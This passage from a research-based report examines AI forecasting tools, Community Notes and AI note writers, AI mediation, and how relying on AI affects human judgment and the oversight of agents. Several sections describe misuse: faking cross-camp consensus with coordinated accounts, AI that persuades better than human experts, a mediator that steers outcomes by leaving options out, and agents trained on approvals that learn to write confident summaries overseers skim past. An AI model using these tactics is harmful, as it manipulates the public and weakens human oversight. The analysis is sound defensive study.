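|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Average of the two | 0.675 | 0.176 |
| AI alone | 0.750 | 0.1625 |

The official forecasts better with the tool, but would do better still by copying the tool's forecasts. An experiment comparing officials with and without the tool would therefore show a benefit, even though comparing assisted officials with the AI alone would suggest leaving the forecasts to the AI.

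A person can still improve on the AI if their errors differ. The AI's estimate here is 0.05 too low, so averaging the two estimates improves on it whenever the official's is between 0.75 and 0.95. If the official's estimate is 0.9, the average is 0.825 and the expected score falls to about 0.161. The official is more likely to help when they know something the AI doesn't, such as a private warning from the regulator, than when they just have a different hunch.

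De Neufville lists some gaps that a person might fill. AI forecasters can't open every webpage, sometimes misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. But he thinks judgment matters less to forecasting than he once believed, because an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour.

He also writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Metaculus Pros did so, then the near-tie of 2026 was between people with AI and AI alone, and the people added very little on average. Forecasting tools therefore seem likely to replace forecasters more than strengthen them on well-defined, short-range questions. This need not worry supporters of augmentation tools, who mainly want to inform decision-makers, but decision-makers need to be willing to defer to the tool's estimate.

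### From probabilities to decisions

A better forecast can also leave a decision unchanged. Suppose the ministry must pay €70 million now for a vaccine that would be worth €100 million if the trial succeeds and nothing if it fails. The ministry should buy if the chance of success is above 70%. The official who moved from 60% to 67.5% after consulting the AI would still refuse, and would give up an expected gain of €10 million if the true chance is 80%. If the vaccine cost €50 million, the official would have bought it without consulting the AI. Accuracy is most valuable when the forecast is near the point where the decision changes.

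Ministers also usually need to know what would happen if they acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts at the Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters.

An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose an AI forecasts more hospital admissions if the ministry buys ten million doses than if it buys six million. The forecast could be correct even if the vaccine does no harm, because a ministry that buys ten million doses probably has reason to expect a bad winter. The ministry needs a causal forecast, which compares the two purchases in the same winter. This comparison is harder to score because only one of the purchases will happen.

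Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes two products that would help people use forecasts when making decisions. One, "ambient superforecasting", would work like a search engine. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years, and the system would turn this into several precise questions, forecast each one and explain how the results might differ from what the user had in mind. It might also warn users when its record on a subject is poor.

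"Scenario planning on tap" would help users decide what to do. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, and the system would simulate hundreds of times how it might unfold. Models would play the main actors, and another model would act as game master, deciding what follows from their choices. The system would then report the common outcomes and the moments when small changes mattered most. Forethought thinks a basic version of each product is already possible, but is less confident about improving this one. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and a bias in the game master would affect every run. The simulations might reveal a possibility the user had overlooked, but the share of runs in which an event occurs is not yet a reliable estimate of its probability.

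Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want one but underestimate the danger. Its author's estimate of the risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it. The paper also suggests that AI for understanding the world can advance separately from AI for building technology, partly because understanding gives less clear feedback. Forecasting does give clear feedback, because questions resolve and developers can train models on the outcomes. These training methods may resemble those used for agents more than Forethought's distinction implies.

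There is little evidence so far that decision-makers act on better forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, founders say that hedge funds are the quickest to buy and that some customers use AI forecasts when they trade. The startup Mantic says it has worked for the British government and supplies an American company with scenarios about regulation. These are the sellers' own accounts, and they don't show that a forecast changed any official's decision.

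Hedge funds are a natural first market because a trader can act on a probability the same day and soon learn whether the trade made money. Forethought expects adoption in a ministry to depend on an official who is willing to risk their reputation on the tool. A good track record would make that risk easier to take, though Forethought also warns that people might come to trust the tools too much. The official would need to know the tool's record on vaccine trials in particular, since a strong average across elections, share prices and oil might hide a poor record on medicine.

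## Tools for fact-checking and group deliberation

Many public disputes, unlike forecasts, are never settled by events, and people who distrust each other rarely accept the same judge. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, deals with this by publishing corrections that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a divided group can accept.

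### How Community Notes ranks a correction

A volunteer who sees a misleading post can write a short note with a source. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and an algorithm uses the ratings to determine whether the note appears under the post for all readers. Twitter, as X was then called, launched the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it recommended notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, which made it easy for a large like-minded group to get its own notes recommended.

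Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which predicts every rating as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where r̂ is the rating that rater u should give note n, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful. Raters' general tendency to approve of notes is μ, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and only this number decides whether X publishes it.

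The algorithm uses matrix factorisation. It starts with a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes and looks for the few numbers per rater and per note that best reproduce the ratings. It has no information about anyone's politics, but Li and Bakker note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that the viewpoints it finds closely match political ideology, with negative numbers for left-leaning raters and positive ones for right-leaning raters.

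The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 · (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

where r is the actual rating. The first part penalises wrong predictions and the rest penalises large numbers. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the algorithm attributes approval to shared politics wherever it can, and credits the note only with what politics can't explain. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between needs more ratings.

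For a small example, imagine three notes on a post that wrongly claims a vaccine has failed its final trial. Each gets ten ratings. To keep the arithmetic short, fix μ at 0.2, treat all raters as equally lenient (i_u = 0), and give left-leaning raters a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Minimising the formula then gives these scores:

| Note | Ratings | Share helpful | Viewpoint f_n | Helpfulness i_n | Published? |
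|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 on the left, all helpful | 100% | −0.67 | 0.13 | No |
| B | 8 on the left, all helpful; 2 on the right, both unhelpful | 80% | −0.50 | 0.29 | No |
| C | 5 on each side, 4 of each 5 helpful | 80% | 0 | 0.59 | Yes |

Note A has unanimous support and would rank first in a simple vote, but it scores lowest because a left-leaning viewpoint explains all its ratings with little penalty. Notes B and C are equally popular, but only C has support that raters' politics can't explain.

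The original algorithm then ran again without the raters it had classed as unreliable, including anyone whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. These filters removed about half of all raters. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that the results determine both which notes appear and which contributors shape public discourse. A volunteer who regularly spots errors before others do would look unreliable under the 66% rule. The algorithm also measures only one kind of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps viewpoint to a single dimension "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, a note that satisfies both left and right could still divide readers by nationality or religion.

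Wojcik and colleagues tested how the selected notes affected readers. In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, people who saw a note on a misleading post were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw the post alone, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a randomised test on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Twitter's own staff ran both studies. Agreement across camps doesn't guarantee that a note is true, but outside researchers have since checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate.

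### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. AI writers research and propose notes, which X labels as AI-generated and volunteers rate under the same rules as human-written notes. Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) that by November an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle was the most prolific contributor. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the think tank R Street found that AI had written 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of published ones up to March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that readers could see.

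*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Community Writer, an AI system built by X's own team, produced 52% of published notes in June 2026. The system first predicts which posts are likely to earn a published note. Language models then research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that volunteers would probably dislike. Over four weeks, the system received 682,889 posts from its largest feed, selected 116,649 as promising, drafted notes for 76,787, submitted notes on 8,981 and had notes published on 946. After submitting notes, it checks their ratings every minute and deletes those that seem likely to fail. It is an autonomous agent because no person approves these steps, but people decide whether the public sees its notes.

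R Street found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. This comparison favors the AI writers, because they could work only on posts that users had already flagged, while people also wrote about posts that few others cared about. For a fairer test, Li and Bakker at MIT ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

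However, on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, which gave them an advantage because early notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings instead, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them about 1 point higher. Among volunteers who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had an average helpfulness of 0.21, against 0.18 for human notes, but the share that would have qualified for publication did not differ significantly. So AI notes are at least as good as human ones by the programme's own standard, with a small advantage that comes mostly from neutral and left-leaning raters.

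Raters' attention is now the scarcest resource. Most notes, whether written by AI or by people, never receive enough ratings for a verdict. R Street calculated that AI writers used 304 ratings for each published note, compared with 908 for human writers, so AI writers make better use of the volunteers' time.

Miller and colleagues say AI writing adds to human work instead of replacing it. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. They infer that volunteers saw the AI note on the posts without a human proposal and felt no need for another. But some of those volunteers might have written a note if the AI had not been faster. R Street found that human output held steady until March, which supports their claim, although AI still wrote only an eighth of notes that month.

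X's team stresses that its AI note writer uses the same public interface as any other and that volunteers have the final say. That does constrain X, but raters can only choose among proposed notes, and X now proposes about half of those that succeed. The models also learn from what raters approved in the past. If raters reward a confident tone or a famous source more than a careful argument, the models will learn to write notes with those features.

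### AI mediation

Unlike Community Notes, which picks from existing texts, a mediator writes a new one. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question, such as who should get a scarce vaccine first. A language model drafts several statements that might speak for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system writes and ranks revised versions in the same way. The members then judge the result.

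The voting rule favours a draft that beats every other draft head to head. For example, five members might rank three drafts. Draft X puts the elderly first, draft Y puts hospital staff first, and draft Z splits the first delivery between the two groups. Two members prefer X, then Z, then Y. Two prefer Y, then Z, then X. The fifth prefers Z. Only one member ranks Z first, but it beats both X and Y by three to two, so the group receives Z.

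The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views tended to move closer together during the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

The main attraction of AI mediation is that software could mediate thousands of groups at once. A 56% preference is a small margin, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The participants also had nothing at stake. A minister who has to defend a compromise to her party, or a union that will lose members over it, may be much harder to satisfy than a volunteer in an online study. The machine also doesn't check whether the opinions it draws on are true, so a group could agree on a statement based on a shared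 mistake.

Bakker later worked with X's team on *Supernotes* (2025), which uses AI to merge several proposed Community Notes into one that more people would accept. Miller and colleagues say its developers tested it offline with recruited participants, so it too remains unproven on a live platform.

Polis, an older system, maps opinions without generating text. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Wojcik and colleagues explain that Polis uses matrix factorisation to sort people into clusters and then promotes statements that have support in every cluster. Taiwan used it in 2015 to consult the public about Uber. Supporters and opponents formed separate clusters, but both wanted passengers to have insurance and drivers to have proper licences. The government drew on these points when it wrote new rules. This is a rare case of a deliberation tool clearly contributing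 to a government decision. It depended on officials having committed in advance to take the results seriously, which few governments do.

### Forethought's designs

Forethought has sketched five tools that would help a whole society see what is trustworthy. The most familiar is "community notes for everything", which would put context next to misleading claims anywhere on the internet. Forethought estimates that a note on a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

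This design would reduce the human control that makes Community Notes credible. Notes would be published faster because AI classifiers would predict whether readers will find them helpful, before readers actually react. The record of X's note writer suggests that such predictions are still weak. Its filters screen every draft for likely approval, but only about a tenth of the posts on which it submits notes end up with a published note. Many of the other posts end up without one because the notes get too few ratings, not because volunteers reject them, so this figure may understate how good the predictions are.

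"Rhetoric highlighting" would underline loaded language and citations that don't support the claim. Forethought calculates that processing an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and cost anywhere from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. At that price, the tool makes sense for a bill before parliament but not for everything a person reads. "Reliability tracking" would score public figures on whether their facts were correct, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. Early prototypes exist, and the harder problems are vague claims, lawsuits, and unreliable people who attack the ratings or set up rival ones.

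"Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI models for bias, manipulation and sycophancy, giving buyers a way to compare models and developers a measure to improve on. "Provenance tracing", the most ambitious of the five and the furthest from being built, would let a reader follow any claim back through its citations to the original data. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but errors accumulate when one AI judgment builds on another, and the system would be most useful only once it covered a lot of material.

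Forethought expects the main obstacle to be adoption, because these tools help most when many people use them, but few people would seek them out. One reader who commented on *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) pointed out that developers have built web-wide annotation many times and that browser extensions almost never spread widely. Even ad blockers, which nearly everyone would benefit from, reach only about 30% of internet users. Another reader suggested putting the tools inside AI assistants, which people already consult. Community Notes avoided the problem because X showed the notes to readers who hadn't asked for them. This part of the proposal therefore depends more on the owners of large platforms than on the people who build the tools.

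### How the same abilities can do harm

An AI system that can write a correction acceptable to both political camps can also write propaganda for both. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters more because it measures behavior, not just stated beliefs.

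In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Models persuaded mainly by including many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. An epistemic tool also has to supply many relevant facts, so a user can't easily tell a good briefing from a persuasive one.

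A biased mediator could be harder to notice than a biased advocate, because participants can object to what a draft contains but are much less likely to notice that a compromise was left out. In the vaccine example, the group would accept draft Z if it saw all three drafts. If the mediator never wrote Z, members would still vote freely and read nothing false, but the fifth member would decide between X and Y, and a company or government that knew this person's leanings could predict the outcome.

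Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues also propose automated negotiation, in which a neutral system would find bargains using confidential information from each side. Confidentiality would let the parties reveal what they would really accept, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the system had favoured one of them.

Small groups could use such tools to coordinate against everyone else. On Community Notes, the algorithm infers people's viewpoints only from their ratings. A group could therefore run some accounts that rate like the left and others that rate like the right, then have them all approve the same note to fake agreement across camps. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences, such as looking for cliques that rate together and holding back provisionally successful notes until more ratings arrive. Its analysis covers only the core algorithm, so it doesn't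 show how well those defences work.

Whoever gets a strong tool first may also keep the advantage. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* warns that people may come to trust an early, flawed system so much that a better one can't replace it. Community Notes already has a mild version of this problem, because early notes attract more ratings and X's writer is usually first. Forethought also expects that unequal access to the best models and the most computing power will favour abuse. If most people learn about the world through AI systems, altering a few of those systems could influence more people than any newspaper can. In a footnote, Forethought raises the possibility that an elite keeps accurate tools for itself and deliberately leaves everyone else confused.

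Forethought thinks these effects reinforce themselves, since people with good information are better at recognising good tools. But it notes that people adapt to deception and that a claim's origin is hard to fake, so some tools may favour honest users even when everyone has them. This is a reason to work on provenance tools before persuasion or negotiation tools, whose benefits depend much more on who uses them.

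### Safeguards and their tests

The best-tested safeguard is to let people with opposing views decide what gets published. It has kept working on X through years of use and a large influx of AI-written notes. It works only while enough people are willing to rate notes, and it is better at protecting readers from notes that one camp dislikes than from errors that both camps share.

Open code and data let outsiders check the system. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that anyone can reproduce the algorithm's decisions, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes researchers doing this for its core component. R Street and Indicator could count AI notes only because X publishes the data. Most AI assistants offer nothing comparable, so outsiders could not count the corrections they make in private conversations.

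X also makes AI writers pass an entrance test. At least 95% of their notes must contain working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model checks that the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating. The test excludes careless writers, but a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the note. X's own writer compares screenshots of its sources with any pictures or video in the post, but X doesn't require other AI writers to do this.

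Forethought's main proposal against hidden bias is the flip test. A tester gives a model two identical scenarios, except that the companies or political parties swap positions, and checks whether the answer changes. The same test would suit a mediator. If the tester swapped the opinions of the elderly and the hospital staff and the final statement still leaned towards the elderly, the mediator would be favouring a group rather than an argument. Flip tests take little effort to run, but a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time. It would also like many independent groups to have access to an institution with the technical skill to verify AI methods for them. This is still only a proposal, and rivals would have to trust the same institution or each have their own.

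## What using the tools does to people's own judgment

An AI forecaster might help a health official make a better decision today. Over months of use, it might also make the official better or worse at forecasting alone, and more or less likely to notice its mistakes. Researchers measure these effects in different experiments, but people often cite evidence of one as if it proved another. A ministry whose forecasts improve after it buys a tool still doesn't know whether its staff could produce a decent estimate during an outage, or would notice if the tool confused two vaccines.

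### Deciding with a tool

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers to examine the same question for generative AI. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which puts results from different tasks on one scale.

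| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

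AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers behind the 2026 figures. The authors checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they warn that small studies with large effects may have inflated the benefit of working with AI over working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly good evidence.

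In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team got both results by running the same experiment on different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

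In over 95% of these systems, the person had the final say. The accuracy of such a pair is

A(1 − h) + (1 − A)c

where A is the AI's accuracy, h is the share of its right answers that the person overturns, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. On the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5% of its right answers, and they corrected too few wrong ones to make up for it.

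A person reviewing an AI's answers improves accuracy only if the share of errors they catch, divided by the share of right answers they overturn, is greater than A / (1 − A), where A is the AI's accuracy. For an AI that is right 73% of the time, that threshold is 2.7. For one that is right 95% of the time, it is 19, so a person who catches half the errors must overturn fewer than about 2.6% of the right answers to improve accuracy. Someone who improves a mediocre tool's answers may therefore make an excellent tool's answers worse. A ministry may still want an official to have the final say for accountability, but it shouldn't assume that this makes the answer more accurate.

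Dividing a task between people and AI may help more than having both answer the same question. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In the newer analysis, combinations that divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI performed better alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. The ministry could let the tool forecast winter admissions while the committee decides how much it is worth paying to prevent one.

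### Judging without the tool

In several experiments, researchers took AI away from people who had been using it and tested them again. In most of these experiments, those people did worse than people who had never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked participants to solve fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems.

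In the first experiment, with 305 people in the final sample, the AI group solved 57% of those problems and the control group 74% (Cohen's d, nearly the same measure as g, was −0.45). But the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve easy problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that screening by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment, with 585 people, tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77% (d = −0.20). A third experiment extended the finding to reading comprehension.

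How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, although the two groups had started out about equal. Participants chose their own approach, so the difference might partly reflect their motivation. The session took about 15 minutes, and nobody's pay depended on right answers. People who copied answers missed some practice, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

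Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger effect in a much smaller trial. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of the programmers an AI assistant. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library (d = 0.74) and didn't finish significantly faster. The researchers used screen recordings to identify six ways people used the assistant. In three of these, people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and average quiz scores were between 65% and 86%. Averages for the other three were between 24% and 39%. All of these averages are very rough because the six patterns were drawn from only 26 AI users.

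*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which around 1,000 high-school students practised maths either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, but the students who had used it scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without AI. A second version of the assistant, designed to guide students as a tutor would, largely avoided this harm.

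For epistemic tools, the most relevant study is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. The AI improved their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items straight after a discussion had fallen by 15.3 points. Their accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. That pattern fits tiredness or a brief dependence on the AI better than a lasting loss of skill. The study had no control group, so the researchers couldn't rule out that boredom or harder items caused the decline.

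What counts as harm also depends on what people would have done instead. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes measuring the

epistemic transfer effect = Y_tool − Y_other

where Y_tool is people's unaided accuracy on new claims some time after practising with the tool, and Y_other is the same for people who did something else. Suppose analysts who check claims with an AI for a month later score 66% alone. Those who checked by hand score 72%, and those who checked nothing score 62%. The effect is then +4 points compared with doing nothing and −6 compared with practice. An advocate could truthfully say that the tool taught people something, and a critic that it cost them skill they would otherwise have gained.

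Evidence on people who already have a skill is weaker. Trattner describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, but other things may have changed at the same time. Trattner also cites an experiment on dynamic decisions that found neither a loss nor a gain after people stopped using AI. Surveys that link heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking can't settle the matter, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, because they don't follow people over time. The risk is therefore clearer for a junior analyst who never learns to build a forecast by hand than for a senior epidemiologist who has done it for twenty years.

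### Catching the tool's mistakes

Someone who can no longer make an estimate without a tool may also be unable to recognise when the tool gives a bad one. Losing the unaided skill would matter little if the tool were always available and always right. Most people, for example, manage well without long division.

Most of the experiments on skill loss didn't test this. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the right answers, and Rani and colleagues removed the 6 of their 55 news items that the AI had misjudged. Shen and Tamkin come closest. Their quiz included finding errors in code, and the AI group was worse at finding them. In a fact-checking experiment that Trattner reports, imperfect AI verdicts made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using the tool.

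Adding an explanation to an AI's answer does not reliably prevent overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. A link to the sentence in a trial report that gives the vaccine's success rate would meet this condition. Two pages explaining why the coming winter will be mild might not, because an official would have to redo most of the forecast to find a flaw.

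Researchers usually measure overreliance by how often people accept wrong answers. Someone who rejects everything the AI suggests would get a perfect score on that measure. A fair trial also has to measure how often people reject right answers, because with an accurate tool these can easily outnumber the errors people catch.

### Designs that keep people thinking

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes users think before they can continue. In the simplest kind, users record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't anchor theirs. In the best-known result, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users often found the most effective designs the most frustrating (recounted in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

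Forcing functions haven't worked in every setting. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people they were meant to help. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing functions made people more inclined to defer to AI.

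Microsoft Research has a programme on AI as a "tool for thought". *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, describes prototypes that help with a report while pointing out conflicts between sources, suggesting other interpretations and asking probing questions. One of the programme's early studies, *It makes you think* (2025), tested "provocations", in which the AI criticises its own suggestions and offers alternatives. They led the 24 participants, who were drawing up shortlists, to question their criteria and their own thinking. That is encouraging, but the study was small and qualitative, and more thinking doesn't guarantee a better shortlist.

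Ghosh and colleagues ran a more rigorous test, in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing along with its draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Doing both seemed no better than identifying assumptions alone and may have been worse.

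However, participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose features by user ratings would have picked the less effective design. This is a reason to doubt that the market will produce tools that strengthen judgment, because customers notice immediately when a tool takes more effort to use but may never find out which errors that effort prevented.

Making sure one understands the AI's work may take only modestly more time. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who delegated everything to the AI took about 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who had the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Spending about a quarter more time is worthwhile for a skill someone will use for years, but not for a task they will never repeat.

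Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that reasoning tools should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they should supply evidence for and against an idea but leave the conclusion to the user. This suits questions of value, such as who should get a scarce vaccine first, but it suits forecasting less well. If the AI forecasts better than the user, hiding its estimate protects the user's independence but makes the decision worse. Trattner wants to test a compromise in which the tool shows the evidence, collects the user's judgment, and only then reveals the AI's answer.

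Helping people now may also conflict with teaching them. In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose AI asked them more guiding questions tended to be better at detecting fake news on their own at the start of a session (r = 0.46), but slightly worse while the AI was helping (r = −0.18). These are exploratory correlations from a small sample, and the AI may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

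### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising autonomous agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. Agents sometimes take harmful or irreversible actions, and developers can't test every sequence of steps in advance, so a person has to watch them work. Plans, tool outputs and approval requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and the person soon approves requests without much thought. The agent also does the work that used to maintain the person's skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

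Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, careless approvals will teach the agent to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make later approvals even more careless.

The argument is plausible, but some parts have stronger evidence than others. Studies show that experienced programmers take shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The evidence that skills fade is mostly about chatbots and older kinds of automation. The feedback loop is presented as a potential danger, not as something anyone has observed.

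They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs someone to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That explains why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Their stronger reply is that agents are changing so quickly that people may never have time to adapt to any one version.

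The concern about losing skill applies to augmentation tools at least as much as to agents, since much of the evidence comes from people who asked a chatbot for answers. An official who reads an AI forecast every morning gets no more practice at estimating base rates than one who supervises an agent. The official who reads the forecast still practises other skills, such as weighing it against the budget and defending the choice to colleagues.

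Fatigue is less of a problem with tools than with agents. A committee that buys vaccines once a year can spend an afternoon on one forecast, while someone supervising an agent may face dozens of requests in that time. A wrong forecast also does no harm until somebody acts on it.

The feedback loop could affect any tool trained on users' approval, and such training is also a cause of sycophancy. Forecasting tools trained on real outcomes can avoid the loop. A tool that drafts policy advice has no such check, so an official who likes reassuring memos may get more of them.

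The risk of skill loss complicates the case for building reasoning tools before agents. If officials spend the years before agents arrive accepting forecasts they can't evaluate, they may be worse at supervising those agents. Nobody knows how likely this is. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence for such skill loss "nascent" and says that how to measure it rigorously is still an open question.

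Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would also work for tools. Staff could regularly do the task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and someone who gains nothing by approving the output could review it. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether people catch them, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

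Planting errors in the tool's output would directly test whether officials still notice when it is wrong, but the test needs many errors to be informative. Suppose the ministry plants 20 wrong forecasts in a year, revealing each one before anybody acts on it, and an official catches 12. The official's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The ministry would need roughly 100 planted errors in each of two periods to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% between them. A large agency could manage that, but a small committee would have to pool its results with others.

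## Deep-research assistants and the line between tool and agent

A deep-research assistant takes a question, searches and reads on its own for several minutes, and returns a long report with citations. OpenAI and Google both sell one under the name Deep Research. A person reads the report and decides what to do, so the product is an augmentation tool, but it is also an autonomous agent because nobody approves the dozens of searches it runs. Anyone who wants tools to come before agents therefore has to decide how to treat these assistants.

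### From question to report

Suppose an official at the health ministry asks how well vaccines like the one on offer keep people over 65 out of hospital, and how long the protection lasts. According to OpenAI's product guide, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the assistant may begin with clarifying questions. Here it might ask whether to include studies of younger patients. It then proposes a research plan, which the official can edit. She can also restrict the assistant to certain websites, add her own files and interrupt it later to change its focus.

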